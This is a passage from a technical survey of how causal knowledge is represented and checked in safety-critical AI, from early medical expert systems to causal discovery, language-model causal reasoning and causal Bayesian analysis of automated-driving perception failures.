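A knowledge base cannot always store only causal entries and calculate the correlations from them, because often nobody knows the mechanism behind a useful correlation, and some mechanisms are too complicated to write down. For example, an engineer can train a program to recognise fog in a camera image without being able to list everything that gives fog its appearance.

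A single number often can't describe the strength of a causal link. Late detection adds 0.30 to the probability of a collision in fog but 0.18 in clear weather, so an entry that recorded only the average, 0.204, would be wrong for any region where fog is more or less common.

The last field in the table is also too crude. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, borrows three grades of causal link from the computer scientist Peter Szolovits. The weakest is an empirical association, where people have seen a correlation but don't understand the process. The middle grade is a link whose direction they know, but not the conditions under which it operates. The strongest is a link with a well-modelled mechanism. An investigator could reasonably base a claim about a particular crash on a well-modelled mechanism, but not on an empirical association.

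A missing arrow in a causal graph rules out a direct effect, but a missing link in most knowledge graphs means only that nobody has entered one. If a program copies such a knowledge graph into a causal model, the model will rule out a direct effect wherever a link hasn't been entered. The knowledge base therefore needs a way to record that someone looked for an effect and found none.

### Early medical systems

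In the 1970s Sholom Weiss, Casimir Kulikowski and colleagues at Rutgers University built CASNET, short for "causal-associational network", a program that kept causal and correlational links separate. It gave advice on glaucoma, a group of eye diseases that can cause blindness. Kulikowski and Weiss (1982) write in *Representation of Expert Knowledge for Consultation* that they chose glaucoma partly because doctors could already explain most of what they saw in terms of causes. Glaucoma also affects a single organ and has only a few major tests and treatments.

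CASNET's model had three levels: findings, such as a pressure reading, at the bottom; internal states of the eye, such as raised pressure or damage to the optic disc, in the middle; and diseases, which the team defined as causal paths through the states, at the top. The links from findings to states were associations with a degree of confidence. For example, a pressure above 18 millimetres of mercury together with certain adhesions in the eye made it probable (0.6 to 0.8) that the eye's drainage angle had repeatedly closed. The links between states were causal and also had strengths, as in "elevated intraocular pressure usually causes cupping of the optic disc". The program used the associations to mark each state as confirmed, denied or undetermined, then looked for diseases that fitted the pattern.

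A case from a 1976 symposium shows why the causal part of CASNET mattered. An 87-year-old man had sudden pain and blurred vision in one eye. The drainage angle was closed in that eye but open in the other. One specialist on the panel took this difference as a sign of ciliary block, an unusual mechanism, and CASNET's printout listed the same possibility. The program chose the right operation but also recommended the usual drugs, which constrict the pupil. Patients with ciliary block need drugs that dilate the pupil. The team later added a conditional recommendation to cover such cases.

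Of 44 ophthalmologists who rated the program's clinical proficiency at a conference in 1976, 77% called it expert or very competent, and 5% called it inadequate. In Japan two years later, the program substantially agreed with a specialist on 11 of 12 complex cases. These figures measure the opinions of people who chose to try an exhibit and the program's agreement with experts, so they don't show that patients did better.

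MYCIN, a Stanford program from the same period that diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics, used if-then rules for everything. A user who typed "WHY" saw the rule that the program was trying to apply and the goal behind it. Clancey hoped to teach medical students from these rules but found that they contained too little to teach from. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN did not contain this reason. It could apply the rule without it because the steps between age and advice are the same for every patient.

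MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to children doesn't include the reason for it, which is that the drug can stain their teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can tell when to break the rule. Stained teeth might be acceptable, for example, if tetracycline were the only drug likely to save a child's life.

Clancey also found that the common format hid big differences between rules. Some rested on causal arguments, such as the rule that certain bacteria are more likely if a patient is taking steroids, which weaken the immune system. Others used laboratory features to identify an organism, or relied on definitions or everyday facts, such as that a male patient isn't pregnant. Because the format had no field to mark whether a rule was causal, no program could pick out the rules that might support a claim about prevention.

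Asking the experts for their reasons helped less than one might expect, because they often couldn't explain the rules they followed. Students had long learned that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists had discredited the explanation, though the sign was still useful. A knowledge base that included both would have held a good correlational link and a false causal one. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey wrote that the team had once thought of a rule's explanation as an objective account of why the rule was correct. He had come to see it as a record of why someone wrote the rule, which can help later editors but doesn't prove that the medical explanation is true.

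William Swartout, then at MIT, tried to solve the problem by having a program write the advice software and record the reasons behind it. His example was digitalis, a heart drug with a narrow margin between useful and poisonous doses. An older program, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, reduced the dose if a patient's blood calcium was high. It could list the steps in its code, many of them bookkeeping, but it had no information about why calcium mattered. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

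The XPLAIN system started from a small causal model. High calcium, low potassium and digitalis all make it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a fatal rhythm called ventricular fibrillation. A separate principle, which applied to drugs in general, was to reduce the dose when a patient had a finding that causes the same dangerous change as the drug. XPLAIN matched this principle against the causal model, found that high calcium and low potassium both fitted, and wrote code to check for each. A doctor who asked why the program needed a potassium reading got the causal chain from low potassium to fibrillation, the fact that digitalis has the same effect, and the resulting dose reduction.

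The causal model also led Swartout to correct an assumption in the older program, which had treated old age and thyroid trouble as making the heart more sensitive to digitalis. He came to think that they mostly slow the kidneys' removal of the drug. Patient records might not distinguish these two mechanisms, since both can end in poisoning, but they are different reasons for giving less of the drug.

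XPLAIN derived its code and its explanations from the same model, so the explanations were faithful to what the program did. However, an error in the model would make both the advice and the explanation wrong, and a user could not detect it by comparing them. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, reports that the system rebuilt major portions of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor and gave superior explanations. The 1981 paper supports this judgement by presenting sample explanations from the old and new programs. The samples are persuasive, but the paper includes no trial in which doctors used the explanations to catch bad advice.

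### The same predictions, different interventions

Many modern knowledge bases use Bayesian networks to handle uncertainty. A Bayesian network is a graph with arrows and no loops, in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of any combination of values. The arrows in an ordinary Bayesian network only organise this calculation, while each arrow in a causal Bayesian network also stands for a direct causal influence. *CausalKG* (Jaimini and Sheth, 2022) explains that a causal network therefore lets an analyst work out how probabilities would change after an outside intervention, as well as after an observation.

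Data can't always reveal whether a network is causal. The probability that fog and late detection occur together can be written in two ways:

$$P(F)\,P(L \mid F) = P(L)\,P(F \mid L)$$

The left-hand side corresponds to a network with an arrow from fog to late detection, and the right-hand side to one with the arrow reversed. Now add collisions to both networks, with arrows from fog and from late detection and the probabilities used earlier. The two networks agree on everything that a driving log could contain. An engineer who mistook the reversed network for a causal one would nevertheless get different answers about interventions:

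| Quantity | Fog → late detection | Late detection → fog |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate when detection happens to be late | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| Share of foggy encounters if detection is always timely | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Collision rate if detection is always timely | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| Collision rate if detection is always late | 0.24 | 0.343 |

The reversed network implies that a better detector would reduce fog. That mistake is easy to spot because detectors don't affect the weather. A reversed link between two proteins, or between two variables inside a flight controller, would be much harder to spot. A company could test its network on millions of new encounters, find its predictions excellent, and still use it to choose the wrong repair.

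### CausalKG

Utkarshani Jaimini and Amit Sheth of the University of South Carolina designed CausalKG to put a causal Bayesian network inside a knowledge graph. They object that existing graphs, such as ConceptNet, a large collection of general knowledge, reduce causation to a link between two things. Such a link does not record the size of an effect, or a third variable through which part of that effect passes.

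An engineer using CausalKG begins with a causal Bayesian network and observational data. In the worked example, distraction or a slippery road can cause a sudden lane change, which can cause a collision with a car in the next lane. Phone use is one source of distraction, and rain or snow makes the road slippery.

The engineer then adds an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the types of thing in the graph and how they can be related. CausalKG's ontology has three causal types: treatment (the supposed cause), outcome, and mediator (a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome). In the example, the lane change is a mediator. The engineer joins this vocabulary to an existing ontology of driving scenes, so the causal links attach to entries for vehicles, roads and drivers. A query can then include related things that someone drawing a causal network by hand might have missed.

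After that, the engineer estimates effect sizes and attaches them to the links. Most knowledge graphs store facts as triples, such as "distraction – causes – lane change", and a triple has no slot for a number. CausalKG uses an extension called RDF-star, in which a whole triple can be the subject of another, so the graph can attach the size of the effect to the causal claim.

CausalKG allows for three effect sizes. The fog example needs more than one because fog affects collisions both directly and through late detection. If fog is the only common cause, the collision rate would be 0.250 with fog in every encounter and 0.029 with fog in none, so the total effect is 0.221. The natural direct effect is what fog would do if detection were late only as often as in clear weather. The collision rate would then be 0.115, so this effect is 0.086. The natural indirect effect is the change in the collision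 rate if the weather stayed clear but detection were late as often as in fog. The rate would then be 0.110, so this effect is 0.081.

The direct and indirect effects add up to only 0.167. The remaining 0.054 of the total effect arises because late detection does more harm in fog than in clear weather. A manufacturer who read only the indirect effect would underestimate the benefit of a fog-proof detector, which would reduce the collision rate on foggy roads from 0.250 to 0.115.

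Jaimini and Sheth give three queries that the finished graph should support. "What is the likelihood of a vehicle crashing if the driver is distracted?" needs only an association. "What if the driver is distracted?" is about an intervention. They promise too much with the third query, which is whether a collision was due to phone use or to the slippery road. It concerns the actual cause of one crash, but the numbers on the links are averages over many crashes and couldn't be used to tell the two foggy crashes apart. Jaimini and Sheth also match total, direct and indirect effects with the "basic", "direct" and "indirect" causes in a US accident-investigation manual for mines, but the match is only verbal because an investigator uses those terms for causes of a single accident.

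The 2022 paper demonstrates a way to represent causal knowledge, with one small example. It does not test whether the graph's answers are right or whether they help anyone understand a crash, and the benefits for diagnosis, planning and machine learning are proposals. In a later paper, *CausalLP* (2024), Jaimini, Cory Henson and Sheth tested a related idea, predicting missing causal links from those already in a graph. Their data came from simulated videos of colliding objects, and predictions improved when the links had weights. This is evidence that the strength of causal links is worth recording, though the simulated collisions are very different from motorway traffic.

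### Causal claims from the web

CausalKG needs someone to supply the causal network. *CauseNet* (Heindorf et al., 2020) describes an attempt to avoid that work by collecting causal statements from text. A program searched web pages and Wikipedia for phrases that express causation and found more than 11 million causal relations. The paper estimates that 83% of the extractions were correct.

At that rate, nearly two million entries are errors. The errors also accumulate when a program joins links into an explanation. If each link has an independent 83% chance of being correct, a chain of three is entirely correct 57% of the time, and a chain of five only 39%.

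A more serious problem is that an entry in CauseNet counts as correct if the source makes the claim, even if the claim is false. If a web page blames vaccines for autism, an entry that records this is a correct extraction. Heindorf and colleagues acknowledge this and describe CauseNet as a collection of claimed relations. The graph also keeps the sources, so a reader can check who made a claim. But it has no effect sizes, so "fog causes accidents" is little help to an engineer estimating how many accidents a new detector would prevent. In safety-critical work, such a graph is probably most useful as a list of candidate causal links, so that experts building a causal model are less likely to forget one.

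### Systems meant to explain themselves

In the systems described so far, people supply the causal knowledge or take it from text. Some researchers want a system to learn causal links from its own experience and use them to explain its actions. *Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence* (Rörbeck, 2022), a master's thesis at Reykjavík University, sets out four requirements for such a system.

Causal knowledge comes first, and the system must be able to acquire it, since the world may change after the designers have finished. The second requirement is self-inspection, which means that the system can examine, evaluate and revise what it has learned. It must also estimate its confidence in each piece of knowledge, because an explanation that is 51% likely to be right calls for different action from one that is 99% likely. Finally, it needs reasoning, to derive new knowledge from old. Rörbeck argues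 that if a system had nothing to learn, its makers could write all its explanations in advance. (For a driver with one second to brake, they probably should.)

Rörbeck thinks two experimental systems come close to meeting these requirements. One is AERA, which learns many very small causal models. Each has a pattern on its left-hand side and another on its right. When the left-hand pattern occurs, AERA predicts the right-hand one. If the right-hand pattern is a goal, AERA can work backwards and make the left-hand one a subgoal.

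In the thesis's main example, AERA controls a simulated robot arm that can move, grab and release. The arm is holding a cube, and the goal is to put a sphere at position 15. One learned model predicts that a release command leaves the hand empty. Another predicts that a grab command attaches an object to the hand, and a third contains the conditions for this, which are that the hand is empty and in the same place as the object. AERA works backwards from "sphere at position 15" to "hand at position 0", where it can pick the sphere up, and from there to the command "move hand by −25". A program displays these steps, so someone who wants to know why the arm moved can follow them from the command to the goal.

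The explanation is faithful, because these steps did produce the command. But a person produces the explanation using a display program. Rörbeck writes only that it is "quite conceivable that AERA could learn to explain itself" if someone gave it that goal. The example is also unusually favourable to causal learning. Hardly anything in this world changes unless the arm acts, so AERA's own commands serve as experiments, with little else to affect the results. A car on a public road mostly observes changes that it didn't cause.

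The other system, NARS, stores each statement with two numbers, frequency and confidence. Frequency is the share of observations that agreed with the statement, and confidence grows with the number of observations. A black dog raises the frequency of "dogs are black" and a brown one lowers it, but both raise the confidence. NARS can also store that one event tends to follow another, and a user can ask what comes before a given event.

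Rörbeck admits that such a statement isn't necessarily causal. If a car's collision alarm usually sounds just before an impact, "the alarm" is a correct answer to the question of what comes before a crash. NARS entries have a strength and a measure of the evidence, but they don't distinguish causes from warnings. The thesis is not an independent assessment, since its supervisor, Kristinn Thórisson, helped create AERA and its co-advisor, Pei Wang, created NARS.

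### Can a purely learned system explain itself?

Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Explaining* that AI systems acting autonomously in critical domains need a high-quality knowledge base that combines causal and correlational reasoning, and that machine learning should handle only the parts that nobody needs explained. They hold that generative AI methods are unexplainable and will remain so, and that explanations computed afterwards are often not the real reasons for the output. They accept this in a translation program, or in an X-ray program whose users are experts who know its weaknesses, but not in systems that act autonomously in critical domains.

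They illustrate this with two simulated robots, a drone and a ground vehicle, that look for a man's lost keys in his apartment. The vehicle asks what the keys look like and where he last saw them, because its plan for finding a lost object has preconditions. On-screen panels show how each robot interpreted the request, what is on its agenda and why it took each step. When the vehicle finds the keys, it gives the drone a compass direction from the couch but tells the man they are behind the couch. The panels leave out how the robots move and search a space, because learned components control both.

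The demonstration only weakly supports the claim. Looking for keys isn't a critical task, and the paper reports no study of whether the panels help users. The panels mostly show traces of the robots' reasoning, and MYCIN could also give traces of its own reasoning. An observer can learn that a robot asked about the keys because its plan required a description, but not what would have happened if it hadn't asked.

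MYCIN is also a problem for the claim. It was entirely knowledge-based, but Clancey couldn't get adequate explanations from it because its builders had left out the causal knowledge. A knowledge base is therefore not sufficient, and it isn't always necessary either. Engineers can learn a causal fact about a purely learned system by editing the brake lights out of an image and re-running the detector. Nirenburg and colleagues are right that many popular explanation methods don't establish causal facts, but that is a fault of those methods, not a permanent feature of neural networks.

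Their division of labour is also risky. The Uber and Tesla crashes involved failures of perception, and these agents would leave part of perception to machine learning. A hybrid agent in the same position might faithfully explain that it kept going because it had no report of an obstacle. Investigators would then have to examine the learned part to find out why there was no report.

The claim is stronger for explanations of the world than for explanations of the software. Engineers can learn that a detector relies on brake lights by experimenting on it, but they can't learn this way whether fitting brighter lights to trucks would reduce crashes, because that depends on drivers, weather and roads. For that they need causal knowledge from outside the network, and a well-tested knowledge base is a sensible place to keep it.

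### What it costs to build one by hand

Even a successful knowledge base like CASNET took substantial effort to build. The team chose one group of diseases in one organ because it was easy to model, yet the program took most of the 1970s to develop. Specialists from five medical centres contributed, testing it on their own cases and meeting to compare opinions. It had just over 100 states, 400 tests and 200 statements about diagnosis and treatment. Kulikowski and Weiss add that keeping such a knowledge base accurate and up to date takes doctors and computer scientists a lot of time.

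The work also grows faster than the number of states. Since a missing arrow is a claim, someone ought to consider every pair of states, and there are 4,950 pairs for 100 states and 499,500 for 1,000. Experts can dismiss most pairs quickly, but the dangerous omissions are likely to be among the pairs they dismiss.

CASNET's known failures were mostly due to gaps in its coverage. Ophthalmologists at the 1976 conference found it inadequate in two cases, and in both the patient also had a disease other than glaucoma that the model didn't include. Its one clear disagreement with the Japanese specialist concerned Harada's disease, which the American experts would have seen less often. An automated car will encounter far more things that its makers left out, so nobody is likely to build a complete causal model of driving by hand.

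A model of one hazard is much more realistic. To explain failures caused by impaired cameras, engineers might need a few dozen variables, such as fog, glare, dirt on the lens, contrast, detection distance, speed, grip, and the timing of the driver's alert. They could test many of the links on a track. The model would also need to list the conditions under which nobody has tested it, so that the system could warn users when the model no longer applied.

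## Where causal knowledge comes from and how it is checked

Engineers who build a causal model of impaired cameras can get its causal links and probabilities from experts, experiments and simulations, logs of past drives, or text, now mostly by asking a language model. Most good causal models will need more than one of these sources, because each can miss links or get them wrong.

### Experts

Experts usually supply the causal graph because they know the mechanisms. An optical engineer knows that fog scatters light on its way to the lens, and can rule out the reverse arrow without logged data. Experts can also justify leaving an arrow out, which is a stronger claim than including one.

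But experts disagree, even about well-studied subjects. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an 11-variable graph of Alzheimer's disease that researchers assembled from five specialists' separate graphs. They kept any link that at least two of the five had drawn, so the "consensus" may include links that three specialists left out.

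Experts are better at identifying causal links than at estimating their probabilities. Someone who knows that fog delays detection may not know whether it does so in 30% of encounters or 50%. In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend that experts draw the causal graph and that the probabilities come from data.

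### Experiments and simulation

An experimenter who sets a variable removes the influence of all its usual causes, including those nobody thought of. If a manufacturer chooses at random which cars get a new detector, neither weather nor speed can explain a large difference in collisions between the two groups.

An experiment can show that one variable affects another without showing that the effect is direct. If engineers make fog on a test track and collisions increase, fog causes collisions, but it may do so only by delaying detection. To justify a direct arrow from fog to collisions, the engineers have to vary the fog while holding detection fixed. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave experimental results to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked which variables directly affected an outcome. The model identified exactly the right variables for 14 of 15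 simulated systems when the experiments held the other variables fixed, but for only 9 when they didn't.

Relying on experiments also means assuming that test conditions resemble real ones. Artificial fog may scatter light differently from natural fog, and drivers on a track know that someone is watching them. Some experiments are too dangerous to run, such as sending cars with poor detectors towards pedestrians.

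Simulation avoids the danger of real-world experiments, and engineers can replay a simulated crash with one thing changed. But a simulator is itself a causal model that somebody wrote. If it omits the effect of glare on cameras, no number of simulated drives will reveal that effect. Simulators are good for working out the consequences of mechanisms that engineers already understand, such as braking, but poor for discovering new ones.

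### Observational data

Causal discovery means using an algorithm to infer a causal graph from data. The best-known method is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the links that the data don't support.

Suppose a car's log records, for each encounter, whether the processor is hot (H), whether there is a backlog of unprocessed camera frames (B), and whether detection is late (L). There is a backlog in 20% of encounters. The processor is hot in 80% of encounters with a backlog and 10% of those without. Whether or not the processor is hot, detection is late in 50% of encounters with a backlog and 5% of those without.

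The algorithm first looks for pairs of variables that are independent. Detection is late in 35% of encounters with a hot processor and about 7% of those with a cool one, so heat and lateness are correlated. But whether the processor is hot or cool, detection is late in 50% of encounters with a backlog and 5% of those without one. Heat and lateness are therefore independent given the backlog, so the algorithm removes the link between them. It keeps the other two links, which gives H – B – L.

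It then tries to add arrowheads. If heat and late detection were both causes of the backlog, they would be independent overall and correlated among encounters with a backlog. The data show the opposite, so the algorithm rules out H → B ← L, but it can go no further. If the log shows that backlogs begin before detection is late, two graphs remain: the chain H → B → L and the fork H ← B → L. They fit equally well because

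$$P(H)\,P(B \mid H)\,P(L \mid B) = P(B)\,P(H \mid B)\,P(L \mid B)$$

Both graphs are believable. A hot processor may slow down to avoid damage and so create the backlog, or a backlog may make the processor work harder and heat up. Keeping the processor cool would reduce late detections from 14% of encounters to about 7% if the chain is right, but would achieve nothing if the fork is right. An engineer could probably find out which is right in an afternoon by heating the processor and watching the queue, whereas more driving data wouldn't settle it.

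The algorithm also relies on two assumptions. One is that no common cause is missing from the data. If the fork is right and the log has no column for backlogs, the algorithm will keep a link between heat and late detection, although neither affects the other. A variant called FCI allows for hidden common causes, but it leaves more links undecided. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) tested how hidden causes affect methods that trace a fault to its source. On a laboratory device, hiding the true cause reduced one method's score from 100% to 50%, while a method designed for hidden causes scored almost the same as before.

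The other assumption, called faithfulness, is that effects don't cancel out. Fog makes collisions more likely but also makes drivers slow down. If the two effects canceled exactly, fog and collisions would be uncorrelated, and the algorithm would remove the link. Liu and colleagues prove that exact cancellation has zero probability in their simulated systems, where the strengths of the links are random. But engineers often design controllers to cancel effects, and safety-critical systems contain many of them. Cruise control, for example, adjusts the throttle to offset the effect of hills on speed. If it works well, slope and speed will be uncorrelated in the log.

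Rare accidents make this harder. If one encounter in 100,000 ends in a collision, a log of a million encounters contains about ten. Dividing those by fog and late detection leaves two or three per group, too few to reveal much of a correlation. The algorithm treats variables as independent when it finds no correlation between them, so it will tend to delete real causes of collisions. A database that contains only crashes avoids the shortage but creates false links. Fog and worn brakes may be unrelated, but crashes in clear weather must have some cause other than fog, so worn brakes will be more common in those crashes than in crashes in fog.

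### How well discovery algorithms do on real data

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 causal discovery methods, including recent neural networks trained on large collections of simulated systems. It scored each method by F1, which combines the share of reported links that are correct with the share of true links that the method finds, and has a maximum of 1. On 13 real datasets, the best method scored 0.39. The method that performed best on the simulated systems using observations alone scored between 0.52 and 0.63 there, but 0.21 on the real data. On the seven datasets that included interventions, the best score was 0.46.

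A shortage of data explains only part of this. In tests on simulated systems with 30 variables, the leading method's score rose from 0.43 with 100 observations to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000. The scores on real data may also understate how well the algorithms perform, because experts supplied most of the "true" graphs and might have made mistakes.

Rivers provide a more reliable test, since water flows downhill. *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) used five years of readings from hundreds of German measuring stations to test whether methods could identify which stations were upstream of which. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For chains of three stations, ordering them by average flow scored 0.81, and the best discovery method scored 0.79. For random groups of five, the discovery methods scored between 0.60 and 0.80, and the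 best simple rule scored 0.75. The methods had trouble with rain, a common cause that can affect many stations at once, and with delays that change as rivers rise. The paper reports each method's score with its best-performing settings, which nobody could choose without already knowing the answer.

An engineer should treat a graph from these algorithms as a list of links to investigate rather than accept it unchecked. A simple fact about the domain, such as that rivers get bigger downstream, can be as useful as a sophisticated algorithm.

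### Language models

A language model can propose a causal graph in seconds, including causal directions that data alone can't determine. Like the web-based collection CauseNet, it may repeat common but false claims, and it can also make up links.

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models shouldn't decide whether a causal link exists or which way it points. A language model predicts each word from all the words before it. Suppose a sentence says that rain wets the ground and people then walk carefully. The model's prediction about walking depends on both the rain and the wet ground, but in the causal chain, the rain makes no further difference to how people walk once the ground is wet. The paper concludes that language models learn correlations between words and have no theoretical basis for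 identifying causes.

This shows that training doesn't guarantee causal knowledge, but it doesn't show that the models have none. Even text by someone who understands rain can be predicted word by word, so being predictable in this way doesn't show that a text was produced without causal knowledge. Models can also learn about interventions without carrying any out, because many texts report the results of experiments.

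Their practical objection is stronger. A program that treats a language model's guesses as established facts loses the guarantee that enough data will lead to the right graph. They propose using the language model to suggest where to search and a statistical score to choose the graph, and they report that this outperformed both traditional methods and earlier uses of language models. Yet the chain and the fork in the processor example get the same score on any data. If the language model suggests starting from the chain, the search may stay there, and the causal direction will still have come from the language model.

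Srivastava and colleagues prevented the PC algorithm from removing any link that a language model had proposed. Wu and colleagues advise against this, but it improved some graphs. On the Alzheimer's graph, the algorithm alone had an F1 of 0.51, the language model 0.56 and the combination 0.66. On a graph of bus delays in Sweden, the figures were 0.57, 0.31 and 0.67. On a COVID-19 graph with 63 variables, no method had an F1 above 0.07. On a smaller COVID-19 graph, the combination found 80% of the true links, compared with 45% for the language model alone, but the share of reported links that were wrong rose from 10% to 36%. That error rate may be acceptable in a list of links to test, but not in a safety case.

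These experiments used models from the GPT-4 era, and some newer tests don't show clearly how much has changed. A common test is the Asia network, an eight-variable model of lung disease that has been in textbooks and software for decades. *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (Patel, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on it, while weaker models included too many links. Some, for instance, drew an arrow directly from smoking to breathlessness and skipped the diseases in between. However, *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that even the small model gpt-5-nano could reproduce the Asia network almost perfectly from memory, but not the other networks the researchers asked for. GPT-5.2's score is therefore weak evidence that it can work out new causal links.

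The tests by Liu and colleagues are more informative because the variables had random names, so models couldn't answer from memory. Thirteen models had to find the direct causes of an outcome with a budget for observations and experiments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right causes every time in one set of tests. Weaker models mostly failed at designing experiments, because they either never tested a variable or didn't hold the others fixed. Giving one of them 125 times the budget raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, but it still ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of attempts. Written instructions got three other models to run controlled experiments, and their success rates were 87%, 73% and 40%.

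The best language models can now discover causes by experiment, at least when every relevant variable is visible. The tests by Liu and colleagues included no hidden causes, which are common on real roads.

Wu and colleagues' advice still makes sense for safety-critical work, though for a different reason. A safety case needs evidence that other people can check. A language model's opinion isn't such evidence, however often it is right, but an experiment it designed can be if engineers examine the design and repeat the experiment. They need to examine the design because a language model's causal work can run without an error message and still be faulty. In *CausalVerify*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) checked 426 causal analyses of this kind, all written by language models, and 15.5% failed.

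### A perception system with two sensors

Gansch and colleagues show how engineers could combine an expert's graph with data. They invented their probabilities to resemble those of a real perception system.

The paper's first example is a camera whose performance depends on brightness and weather. The first column of figures below gives the share of objects the camera misses when the brightness happens to be at a given level, and the second gives the share it would miss if engineers set the brightness to that level. Both follow from the paper's probabilities.

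| Brightness | Missed, as observed | Missed, if set |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| High | 4.8% | 5.9% |

Bright images look best in the log only because they mostly come from sunny days. An engineer who relied on this pattern and brightened the images would raise the overall share of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%. Moving the images towards medium brightness would reduce it to 5.39%.

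The main example has two sensors. Sensor 1 misses more objects when they are small or partly hidden, and sensor 2 misses more when they are far away or traffic is dense. A program combines the two outputs and rarely misses an object unless both sensors do. Safety engineers would traditionally analyse such a system with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a failure to the basic events that could produce it. Standard fault trees treat those events as independent, but the experts' graph has arrows from traffic density and object size to whether an object is partly hidden, because dense traffic hides objects and small objects are easier to hide.

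From the graph and the probabilities, the engineers can calculate how each condition affects the rate at which the whole system misses objects:

| Condition | Miss rate, worst state compared with reference state | Reduction if the condition were always in its reference state |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density (high or low) | 9.6 times | 78% |
| Distance (far or close) | 5.4 times | 57% |
| Hiddenness (largely or not at all) | 4.0 times | 49% |
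| Size (small or normal) | 2.7 times | 12% |

For hiddenness, the correlation would suggest a reduction of 60% rather than 49%. Hidden objects tend to occur in dense traffic, which also impairs sensor 2, so the correlation includes some of the harm that traffic does. The same confounding distorts a standard fault-tree measure of importance. Hiddenness ranks third of the four conditions in the fault tree, but first when the engineers apply the measure to the network without correcting for traffic.

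The engineers can also measure the effect of each causal route separately. Dense traffic could cause misses by hiding objects from sensor 1 or by impairing sensor 2. The route through sensor 2 alone accounts for 82% of the effect of dense traffic, and the route through sensor 1 alone accounts for 2%. The rest occurs when both routes act together. A manufacturer worried about dense traffic should therefore start with sensor 2.

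These conclusions depend on the experts' graph, which contains no common cause of sensor failures except traffic. If it rained heavily in 1% of encounters and each sensor missed 20% of objects in that rain, this omitted cause would triple the miss rate, from 1.9 to about 5.7 per 10,000 objects. Gansch and colleagues say that the approach still needs validation with data from a real system.

### Critical driving situations

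Some of the same researchers had already used causal models to study dangerous situations that don't always end in a crash. In *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) measure how critical a situation is by comparing the braking or steering it demands with what the car can deliver. In the first foggy crash described earlier, stopping within 60 metres would have taken two-thirds of the available braking. On the icy road it would have taken 1.8 times what was available, so timely detection couldn't have prevented that crash. Engineers can calculate this measure for every encounter, so they don't have to wait for collisions. But a model of criticality helps prevent collisions only to the extent that the measure predicts them.

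Their main example is low friction between tyres and road. The analyst draws a graph of what reduces friction, such as rain and low temperatures, and of how friction affects criticality. The analyst asks whether the graph explains when low friction occurs, whether low friction explains the critical situations, and how large its effect is. If the effect is large enough, the analyst asks whether a proposed safety rule would reduce that effect.

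For example, a rule might forbid automated driving when there is heavy precipitation and the temperature is at or below freezing. Koopmann and colleagues contrast this with a rule to keep at least five metres from other vehicles. The second rule may also reduce average criticality, but it won't stop a car sliding off an empty icy road and makes the car keep a pointless distance from parked vehicles. A rule that targets a known cause, like the first, is also easier to defend in a safety case, because engineers can say which danger it addresses and test whether it works.

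### When a correct model gives only a range

Based on the earlier figures, the probability that timely detection would have prevented a late-detection crash in fog is between 75% and 100%. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013, first presented in 2000) call this the probability of necessity (PN) and show how to calculate limits on it even when there is a confounder like fog.

Across all weather, 48 of every 1,000 encounters involve late detection and a collision, and 25.2 involve timely detection and a collision. If detection were always timely, there would be 36 collisions per 1,000 encounters. The 25.2 collisions with timely detection would still happen, because nothing changes in those encounters. The other 10.8 must come from encounters in which detection was actually late.

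At one extreme, all 10.8 are among the 48 late-detection collisions, so timely detection would have prevented 37.2 of the 48, or 77.5%. At the other extreme, all 10.8 are late-detection encounters that ended safely but in which early braking would have caused a crash. Timely detection would then have prevented all 48. Writing x for late detection, x′ for timely detection, y for a collision and y′ for none, the general formula is

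$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{P(y) - P(y \mid do(x'))}{P(x,y)}\right\} \le PN \le \min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(y' \mid do(x')) - P(x',y')}{P(x,y)}\right\}$$

With the fog figures, the lower limit is (0.0732 − 0.036)/0.048 = 0.775. The upper expression comes to about 2.7, so the upper limit is 1. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow these limits without further assumptions. As before, if early detection never causes a collision, the probability equals the lower limit.

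An expert witness who used the raw collision rates would put the probability of necessity at 91%, from (0.343 − 0.029)/0.343. Epidemiologists often use this calculation, but it gives the probability of necessity only if there is no confounding and the supposed cause never prevents the harm. Here fog is a confounder, and it makes the result too high.

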